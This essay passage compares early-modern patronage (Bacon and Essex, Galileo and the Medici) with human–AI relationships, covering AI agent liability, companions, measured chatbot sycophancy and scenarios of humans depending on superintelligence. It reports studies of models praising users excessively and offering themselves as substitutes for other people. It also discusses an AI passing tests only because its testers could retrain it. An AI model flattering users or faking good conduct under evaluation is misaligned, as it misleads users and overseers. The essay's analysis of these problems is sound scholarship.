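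Bacon also gave Essex frank advice. In 1596 he told him that the queen was bound to worry about a man who was popular, had a following of soldiers and would not let anyone rule him, and urged him to seek a civilian office. Essex took command of an army in Ireland instead, failed there, and came home without permission in 1599. Elizabeth banished him from court and let his main source of income lapse. On 8 February 1601 he marched into London with about 200 followers, expecting the citizens to join him, but hardly anyone did.

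Bacon was one of the Crown's lawyers at Essex's trial eleven days later. Essex said that he had armed himself only because private enemies meant to kill him. Bacon compared him to Pisistratus, who wounded himself, ran into Athens claiming that his life was in danger, and then became its tyrant. Essex retorted that Bacon had once drafted letters describing those same enemies for him to show the queen. Bacon replied that he had wasted more time trying to make Essex a good servant to the queen than on anything else. Later he compared Essex to the duke of Guise, who had entered Paris with a few gentlemen in 1588 and driven out his king. Essex was beheaded on 25 February.

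Bacon then drafted the government's account of the rebellion. He reported that Elizabeth complained he could not forget his old respect for Essex, because he kept writing "my Lord of Essex", and that she had the wording changed. She gave him £1,200 from a fine on one of the rebels.

Bacon defends himself in the *Apology* by arguing that an honest man will forsake his king rather than God, and "his friend rather than forsake his King". He adds that such a man will give up any worldly advantage, and sometimes his life, rather than his friend. This is close to Cicero's rule that friendship does not excuse crimes against the state. It fully justifies Bacon's refusal to join the rebellion, but doesn't explain why he had to prosecute. The saving clause in homage limited what a vassal owed his lord, but did not require the vassal to plead against him. Romans would have found it shocking that Bacon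 prosecuted his friend, since Herennius had refused even to testify against his family's client.

Bacon says that he asked the queen to excuse him from an earlier hearing against Essex in 1600, but that she gave him a part anyway. For the trial, he says only that the duty fell on him along with the other royal lawyers. Refusing would have taken courage, since he still had no paid office and a creditor had had him arrested in 1598. But Gaius Matius, who stood by the dead Caesar, had shown that a man could disapprove of what his friend had done without helping the friend's enemies. Bacon's speeches were also sharper than the case needed, since Essex had openly led armed men through London. The strongest point in Bacon's favour is that he had warned Essex, when he accepted the gift, that it would not bind him to this kind of loyalty.

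Essex's humbler followers suffered more than his grand ones. His friend the Earl of Southampton was condemned with him, but Elizabeth spared Southampton and James released him in 1603. Henry Cuffe, Essex's secretary and a former professor of Greek, was hanged in March 1601 with Essex's steward, Gelly Meyrick. Before his own death, Essex had accused Cuffe to his face of urging him on.

Bacon later found another patron in Buckingham and rose to lord chancellor. In 1621 Parliament convicted him of taking bribes, and Buckingham could not save him. Buckingham wanted the lease of York House, the London house where Bacon was born. Bacon at first refused to give it up and received permission to return to London only after he agreed.

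### Galileo and the Medici

Galileo Galilei looked for a patron to escape teaching. He was a professor of mathematics at Padua, then under Venetian rule, and in 1609 the senate nearly doubled his salary after he gave it a telescope. But he wrote that a republic would always expect public service for its money, and that only an absolute prince could pay him and leave him free to work.

Galileo had taught mathematics to Cosimo de' Medici, who became grand duke of Tuscany in 1609. In January 1610 Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter, and he asked the grand duke's secretary whether to name them after Cosimo or after the whole family. The secretary advised him to choose the family, and in March Galileo published the discovery, calling the moons the "Medicean Stars". That summer Cosimo appointed him mathematician and, at Galileo's request, philosopher, with a salary of 1,000 scudi a year and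 no obligation to lecture.

In *Galileo, Courtier* (1993), the historian Mario Biagioli argues that Galileo's title mattered as much as the money. Professors of philosophy explained what the world was really like, while mathematicians, who ranked below them, only calculated. A mathematician who said that the earth moved was therefore going beyond his subject. As the grand duke's philosopher, Galileo could argue with professors as their equal, and they had to be careful about insulting a man whom the Medici had honoured. Galileo had also given the family an honour that no other client could, by naming the moons of Jupiter after them. Cosimo's ancestors had long used Jupiter as an emblem of their dynasty.

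Biagioli also explains the limits of Cosimo's support. A prince enjoyed watching clever men dispute at his table, but he seldom declared who was right, because he would have lost face if his side turned out to be wrong. Cosimo backed the existence of Jupiter's moons, which anyone with a good telescope could check, but he did not commit himself to the theory that the earth moves, which the Church condemned in 1616.

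Galileo had another powerful admirer in Maffeo Barberini, who in 1620 sent him a Latin poem praising him, titled "Dangerous Flattery". Barberini became Pope Urban VIII in 1623 and received Galileo six times the following spring. Urban allowed Galileo to write about the motion of the earth as a hypothesis. In the *Dialogue* of 1632, Galileo gave the pope's favourite argument to Simplicio, the character who loses every debate. Urban was furious and said that Galileo had deceived him.

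The new grand duke, Ferdinando II, was 22 and did not want a quarrel with the pope. When the Inquisition summoned Galileo, who was almost 69 and ill, Ferdinando lent him a litter for the journey and let him stay at the Tuscan embassy in Rome. The ambassador, Francesco Niccolini, pleaded for him repeatedly. When the grand duke's secretary wrote that Florence would pay for Galileo's keep for only one month, Niccolini replied that he would rather pay for it himself. In June 1633 the Inquisition made Galileo renounce the view that the earth moves and sentenced him to confinement for life. He served most of the sentence in his own house near Florence, and kept his title and salary until he died in 1642.

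Biagioli compares Galileo's trial to the fall of a favourite. Pope Urban VIII had raised Galileo's standing. In 1632 Spanish cardinals were attacking Urban for being soft on heresy, and he could show firmness by dropping Galileo. The comparison helps explain the pope's personal anger and his timing. It explains less about the charge, since the judges relied on the 1616 condemnation of Copernicanism and on an order that the Inquisition said Galileo had received that year. He would have been in danger even if he had never been close to the pope.

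Galileo's friend Giovanfrancesco Sagredo told him in 1611 that he would not find the freedom he had enjoyed in Venice anywhere else. The Venetians had recently defied the pope in a long dispute over jurisdiction, so they might have protected Galileo better than Ferdinando did. But in 1593 they had handed the philosopher Giordano Bruno over to the Roman Inquisition, which burned him. The Medici paid Galileo a salary for 32 years and gave him the time to write his most important books, but they could not keep him safe because they too depended on the pope's goodwill.

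### Followers who left no memoirs

All these men became famous because they rose or fell a long way, so historians cannot use their careers to calculate how often a dependant did well. Dewald estimates that nobles made up about 1 per cent of the French population, and his evidence comes mainly from the wealthiest of them. Carroll says historians still need to reconstruct many more individual followings from the archives, which is slow work. Until they do, nobody can say how many of La Rochefoucauld's 1,500 relatives ever received anything from him.

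An ordinary follower also faced different risks. He seldom had enough power for a rival to want him dead, but he had no cardinal's rank or estate to fall back on if he lost his place. His possible gains were modest and depended on being nearby. Duindam (2018), in *The Court as a Meeting Point*, notes that even lower-ranking servants could use their closeness to a prince to recommend their friends. A valet who helped a cousin get a post was acting as a patron, though a nobleman's memoirs would have mentioned neither man.

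Some people did not need a patron's favour to get a post. The French crown sold more and more offices from the middle of the sixteenth century, and Schilling gives this as one reason kings had fewer posts to give their friends. A lawyer with savings could buy a judgeship without first spending years visiting a patron, although he might still need an introduction to the seller.

Writers are the best-documented lesser dependants. Kettering (1999), in *Household Service and Literary Patronage*, found them working in great households as secretaries, readers and tutors. Paul Pellisson was secretary to Nicolas Fouquet, Louis XIV's finance minister. When Louis had Fouquet arrested in 1661, Pellisson was imprisoned in the Bastille, where he wrote in Fouquet's defence, although Fouquet could no longer do anything for him. Louis released him after more than four years and later employed him as a royal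 historian. Pellisson's loyalty was at least as brave as that of Mousnier's noblemen, and it did not ruin him. The opinions of Fouquet's gardeners, cooks and clerks are lost, but we know about Pellisson's loyalty because he wrote well enough for people to keep his work.

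## Whether these friendships are a model for humans and AI systems

Writers on artificial intelligence have compared AI systems with both sides of an unequal relationship. Some treat the AI system as the dependant, which does what its owner or user wants and may flatter him. Others imagine AI systems far more capable than people, who would depend on them as clients depended on patrons. The first comparison raises the patron's worry about whether his friends are sincere, and the second raises the client's worry about whether his patron will go on helping him. Studies of flattering chatbots are therefore poor evidence about how a far more powerful AI would treat people.

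Nobody seems to have developed the Roman relationship between patron and client as a model for either case. Lawyers have looked to Roman slavery instead, and a software developer has looked to solicitors and guide dogs.

### Roman slaves and AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as buying goods or trading shares with little supervision. When an agent causes a loss, it can be hard to say who should pay. Roman owners faced a similar question, because their slaves ran shops and made contracts but nobody could sue a slave.

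Many owners let a slave manage a fund called the *peculium*. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an owner who had ordered a deal was liable for all of it, but otherwise creditors could recover only up to the value of the fund. If a slave ran a shop with a fund of 10,000 sesterces and owed a supplier 15,000, the supplier could recover at most 10,000 from the owner, unless the owner had ordered the purchase and so owed the full 15,000.

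*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests a "digital peculium", under which an agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover any damage it caused. It also compares agents whose owner has died or cannot be traced with ships, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach.

In *Back to (for) the Future*, Deibel (2021) explains why the Roman rules interest lawyers. A slave was both a person and a thing in Roman law. He could make a valid contract, but no court would enforce it against him, so the jurists had to invent ways to hold his owner liable. Deibel says she wants to learn from the reasoning behind these remedies, not revive them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that Roman law never clearly defined the exact status of slaves, and warns that an equally vague status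 for AI systems could lead to contradictory laws.

Chesterman (2026) calls the analogy between AI systems and slaves "powerful but perilous" in *From Slaves to Synths?*. Slaves were people, and he thinks that equating programs with them risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. He also sees no need for a new kind of legal person, because the law already treats a program's contract as its user's, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, which might own nothing. The writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that treating sentient beings as slaves corrupts the people who do it.

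Chesterman's moral objection is strong, but it does not count against the digital peculium, which is a compulsory deposit and would work as well under another name. The Roman precedent is more useful as a warning, because the owner decided how much to put in the fund and his slave's creditors bore any loss beyond it. A modern version would therefore need a legal minimum. Roman law also let an owner whose slave had stolen something hand the slave over to the victim instead of paying, but this would work badly for programs because the owner could keep a copy.

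These rules determined what outsiders could claim, but they did not make a slave honest with his master. Cicero and Plutarch worried about whether friends would be honest.

### A retainer that can refuse

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, comes closer to that question by proposing the term "artificial retainer" for an AI system that works for one person over a long period. He takes the idea from the solicitor or accountant a client keeps on retainer, and from the guide dog, which will not lead its handler into traffic even if the handler insists. The system would remember past work, act within limits its user had set, raise problems unasked and log every decision. It could refuse an instruction, such as to file a fraudulent document, but would have to give a reason, and the user could overrule it.

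Brady ran a prototype with a single operator for 23 days. For several hours, a fault in the part that checks outgoing answers blocked all of them, including one-word replies. Meanwhile, the part that monitors the system for signs of strain gave calm readings. Brady offers the trial as an illustration and does not claim that the design works in general.

Brady's retainer follows the second half of Cicero's law that friends should neither ask for dishonourable things nor do them. A Roman dependant who refused a request could lose his protector, whereas the retainer has nothing to lose. But a user who can overrule a refusal does not face the same obstacle as a patron whose friend says no. Brady does not claim that the relationship is a friendship. He says that the system does not miss its user, and that admitting this is more respectful than pretending otherwise.

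### What people expect of an artificial friend

People already use AI systems as friends and companions. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) proposes to find out which rules people think should apply to such relationships. It builds on surveys that score each kind of relationship on four functions: care, exchange, hierarchy and mating. Americans in one survey expected siblings to care for each other without keeping accounts or giving orders. They expected less care, and more exchange and hierarchy, between a boss and an employee. The scores also predicted moral judgements. For example, people thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships where they expected more hierarchy. The paper proposes asking the same questions about AI systems that act as assistants, teachers, colleagues and companions,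 but it reports no results.

Unequal *amicitia* would have produced an odd profile in such a survey, because it combined care, exchange and hierarchy under a word that stressed care. A chatbot that someone calls a friend may combine them too, since it comforts its user, takes orders and often costs money. This parallel is an inference that the proposed survey could test.

The Roman comparison is incomplete because it leaves out the company that provides the AI system. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that this company is present throughout the relationship. Parents who hire a nanny also create two relationships, a paid one with her and a caring one between her and the child. Unlike the parents, the company controls what the AI system can do, often for profit.

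The user of an AI companion depends on the company that provides it. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, argues that a relationship which lasts only while a company permits it and the user pays is a subscription, whereas marriage makes each partner vulnerable to the other. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list ways this dependence could hurt people. A company may end the relationship overnight by withdrawing the product. It may also design the companion to keep people talking, as the makers of the chatbot XiaoIce did by optimising it for engagement. Knox and colleagues present most of their claims about harm as hypotheses for others to test.

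### How much AI systems flatter

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it tends to agree with its users or praise them more than it should. Most studies have measured agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured praise, which is harder to judge because the same words can be kind to one person and flattering to another. Congratulating a five-year-old on an easy sum is reasonable, but congratulating an engineer on it is not.

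The researchers sent large language models, the programs behind chatbots, messages from imaginary users with different levels of ability. They scored the quality of each message from 0 to 1 and estimated the score that user would normally get. Suppose a child would normally score 0.2 on a set of sums and an engineer 0.95. If both answer correctly and score 1, the child beats expectations by 0.8 and the engineer by 0.05, so the child has earned more praise. The researchers then subtracted the praise each user had earned from the praise in the model's answer and counted anything left over as excessive.

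| Model | Answers with excessive praise, all subjects | Answers with excessive praise, moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in only 0.3% of its answers on chemistry and 1.3% on economics. On moral questions, an imaginary therapist wrote that being a doctor is good because "being there seems better than walking away". The model called this an answer "that most people would not arrive at naturally".

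People disagree about how much praise is too much. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers and agreed well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed with them less, at about 0.45. A stricter or looser standard would therefore change the percentages, but it could hardly explain the gap between moral questions and chemistry. Plutarch noticed the same pattern in Ptolemy's courtiers, who contradicted the king only about trivial matters.

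Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten versions of real messages. They checked the answers against nine rules, one of which forbids unsolicited praise and compliments. Across all the models, answers broke this rule in 54% of the checks for it. The researchers had picked messages that drew such behaviour from older models, so the results are better for comparing models than for estimating the rate in ordinary conversation.

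Grok-3 broke the nine rules in 67.3% of checks overall, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, in 13.8%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models barely changed between February and September 2026, falling from 30.8% to 28.6%. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not help. Huang and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because developers adjust their models towards answers that people rate highly, and people reliably rate flattery highly.

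### Whether a machine flatters as a courtier did

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, argue that AI sycophancy differs fundamentally from the human kind. A courtier flatters someone above him because he wants something, but an AI system has no rank or career and no self-interest in the usual sense. It flatters people on any subject, usually after they have stated an opinion, and they seldom flatter it back. A courtier also flatters in front of others, whereas a chatbot's user is normally alone with it. The paper is conceptual and does not include an experiment.

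An AI system probably has no interest of its own in flattering people, but the company that makes it gains when they enjoy their conversations and come back. Training on users' ratings also makes pleasing answers more common, even if nobody intends flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic. Courts worked in a similar way. Kings promoted people who pleased them, so courts filled with such people, some of whom may have sincerely admired the king.

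The absence of self-interest may even make the flattery more effective. Like Montaigne's ideal adviser to a king, a chatbot has nothing to gain from the person it advises, but unlike the adviser, it flatters him. Philopappus knew that his companions hoped for favours, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues report that people generally do not suspect praise from AI of having a strategic purpose. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people enjoyed a computer's flattery even when they knew it was insincere. Cicero's Laelius said that flattery can harm only those who enjoy it, and this evidence suggests that most people do.

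Du and colleagues argue more convincingly that conversations with chatbots lack an audience. Rivals at court had good reason to expose a flatterer, and satirists mocked him, but nobody overhears a chatbot telling a lonely person that his plan is brilliant. Bacon thought that men of lower rank spoke more freely in private. A chatbot does not, so its user loses the bystander who might have laughed and gets no franker advice in return.

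Some models also resemble a flatterer who keeps his victim's real friends away. In tests by Huang and colleagues, 63% of the checks for this behavior found answers that offered the AI as a source of comfort or a substitute for other people when a user was in distress or having trouble with a relationship. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, told one user that it was the one person who understood his work.

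Plutarch's test for flatterers, which is to change one's mind and see who follows, works better on a chatbot than on a courtier. A user can defend a plan in one conversation and attack it in another, or present his own essay as a stranger's, and compare the answers without deceiving a friend or causing offence. The test works only if the system keeps no memory between conversations and the user wants to know whether it is flattering him.

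The biggest difference is that anybody with a phone can now have a flatterer, whereas Plutarch and Machiavelli wrote for rulers and rich men because few other people had anyone to flatter them. A flattered private person can't start a war, as a flattered king could, and mostly harms himself and those close to him, but there are far more private people. A user can follow Machiavelli's advice to reward honesty only in a small way, by preferring the franker system. The company can do much more because it decides which answers its training rewards, and the change in Grok suggests that a company can reduce flattery quickly.

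### When people are the weaker party

*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a question on the forum LessWrong, mentions assistant, oracle, tool, genie, coach and friend as possible roles for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. In most of these roles, a person is still in charge. Other writers have asked what would happen if people were not in charge, and why a much stronger party would treat them well.

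Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed answer in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because these institutions could not function without people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems gradually took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system ever rebelled. Voters and consumers would also find it harder to correct the institutions, because losing economic influence would weaken their influence in politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues rely on argument and do not measure how far the process has gone.

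*Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions, but the same reasoning would apply to a patron. Other writers rely on the AI's character. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a superintelligence descended from language models would carry human values because it would have developed from human writing. But human writing also records how hosts treated their poorer guests, and the values it passes on could include those of Juvenal's Virro, who enjoyed watching a hungry man cry.

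*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes the "Shepherd Test", a test of whether an AI can care for weaker beings without exploiting them. People keep animals as pets, breed them for food and experiment on them, and a superintelligence might do similar things to people. An AI that passed would recognize the danger of "domesticating" people, for example by manipulating their preferences, and avoid it.

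The Roman evidence suggests a problem with any such test, though this is an inference, not an objection from the AI literature. People who test an AI system today can still retrain it or switch it off, so they are no better placed to judge its sincerity than King Tarquin was to judge his friends before his exile. A kind system would pass the test, but so would one that treated weaker beings well only because its testers wanted it to.

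Golledge's post on The Philosophy Forum comes nearest to describing clientship. He imagines people who keep their lives and property under law but depend on a more competent AI to survive. He considers whether they should sell themselves to it as slaves and sees no guarantee that it would be kind. If it had no work for them, it might dispose of them as a farmer disposes of a herd. If they asked too much of it, they would be like parasites killing their host. He therefore considers a permanent relationship with limited obligations, which is roughly what Dionysius claimed Romulus set up.

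In the historical evidence, five things helped the weaker party: being needed, having a choice of patrons, a patron's fear for his reputation, enforceable law, and the chance to rise. The writers on AI do not go through these conditions one by one, so the comparisons that follow are inferences. They apply both to people who depend on a company's AI system now and to people who might one day depend on a much stronger AI.

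### Being needed

Roman candidates for office courted humble callers while those callers had votes, and hosts became more distant once the emperors had ended elections. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose influence when institutions stop needing them. Callers still received something, because hosts wanted a crowd at the door and went on paying for one. Vanity can therefore lead a stronger party to support a weaker one, but the handout was small, and an AI system would want human callers only if its training had given it that wish.

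AI companies currently need people's money, and AI systems need people to build and power data centres. Both needs could shrink as machines do more of the work. The dependants who did best in Rome, such as Horace, had something a patron could not easily replace. But hardly anyone would have a skill that a far more capable AI system lacked.

*The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more hopeful precedent. The European aristocracy lost its dominance during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats stayed rich or grew richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. The same could happen to people as AI systems become more influential. The comparison fits people who own land or shares, since aristocrats did not need industrialists to be kind to them. People who live by their work are more like clients, who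 depended on a patron's goodwill.

### A choice of patrons

Libanius's tenants won better terms because they could turn from a landlord to a general, while Salvian's farmers had nobody else to turn to. Chatbot users can also turn elsewhere, and their choice matters because the best model in the tests by Huang and colleagues broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models broke them in around 60%. But someone attached to a particular companion cannot easily take the relationship to another company, just as a client could not take his years of attendance to a new patron. Brady lists the transfer of a retainer to a new system among his unanswered questions.

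People choosing among stronger AIs would have less choice than the number of systems suggests. Leibo and colleagues observe that a few companies supply the large models on which many agents run. If a thousand agents shared one model, a person refused by one might well be refused by the rest. He would be like a Roman who could call at many houses but knew that every great favour came from the emperor.

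### Reputation

A Roman patron who betrayed a client risked disgrace. Leibo and colleagues explain why disgrace is a poor deterrent for AI agents. A person cannot easily change his face or his relatives, but an agent might copy itself, obtain new credentials and carry on, much as dishonest directors close a company and reopen under another name.

One paper describes two ways of rebuilding what it calls "identity friction" among AI agents. The first gives each agent a permanent identity, tied to a human operator where possible, and a deposit that it loses for misconduct. The second defines an agent by its place among others. It can do business only if it has a recognised supervisor and colleagues, who share the penalty if it causes harm. Rome relied mainly on the second method. A patron inherited his family's name and its clients, and if he betrayed those clients he disgraced his relatives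 and descendants.

Published tests already give AI companies something like a reputation. Companies can train a model to do well on a known test, so Huang and colleagues kept a set of longer conversations secret after publishing their opening messages. The two models that did best on the public messages also did best on the secret conversations, which suggests their improvement was real.

A company cares about such results because it has customers. A much stronger AI would care only if it needed the good opinion of someone who minded how it treated people. A patron was judged by other patrons, who had clients of their own and might one day need people's trust. Other AI systems would not automatically have such a reason to mind how an AI treated people.

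### Law

No record shows that anyone enforced the curse on dishonest patrons, and the Aetolians found that entering Rome's *fides* gave them no terms to appeal to. Freedmen did better, because courts limited what a patron could demand. Enforcement is harder with AI agents, which act faster than any court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law can govern them in practice only if a machine can find out, when an agent acts, who is responsible and what authority the agent has. The paper proposes a registrar who links each agent to a legal person, and a "legal interlock" that checks an action against the agreed terms before it happens. This would be better than anything a client had, since he could only complain afterwards, to magistrates from his patron's class.

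Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could also punish an AI agent by seizing its funds or cancelling its registration. They cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems should have some property rights, because an agent that owns something can be deterred by the threat of losing it. An agent would be harder to deter than a Roman if it did not value its funds, but one that did might behave better because of the threat.

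All these proposals depend on a government stronger than the AI system. The praetor could restrain a patron because the state backed him. If AI systems came to run the registers, the interlocks and the courts, people would have only the systems' good faith to rely on, like the slaves whose masters Seneca urged to be kind. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Chesterman has a similar worry when he suggests that the question may one day be whether AI systems recognise us in law.

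### Rising in rank

Marius escaped his family's patrons by winning high office, and Horace, a freedman's son, became the friend of Maecenas. Such careers were rare but possible because Roman rank depended on wealth, office and legal status, which could all change within a lifetime. A gap in ability between people and a superintelligence might never close. The Shepherd Test's comparison of people with animals fits this case better than a comparison with Roman clients, because a dog never becomes an owner, however well it is kept. People might still grow richer without rising in rank, as predicted in the essay about the aristocrats.

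AI systems have a better chance of rising in status. Leibo and colleagues think societies can grant the rights and duties of a legal person separately, so that an agent might make contracts and answer for them in court without having a vote. The Roman freedman had a similar intermediate status, since he could vote but still had duties to his former master.

Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. In AD 56, opponents of re-enslaving freedmen similarly advised Roman masters to be cautious about granting freedom. A government that gave AI systems legal rights might also find those rights hard to withdraw, since the systems could be more capable by the time it changed its mind.
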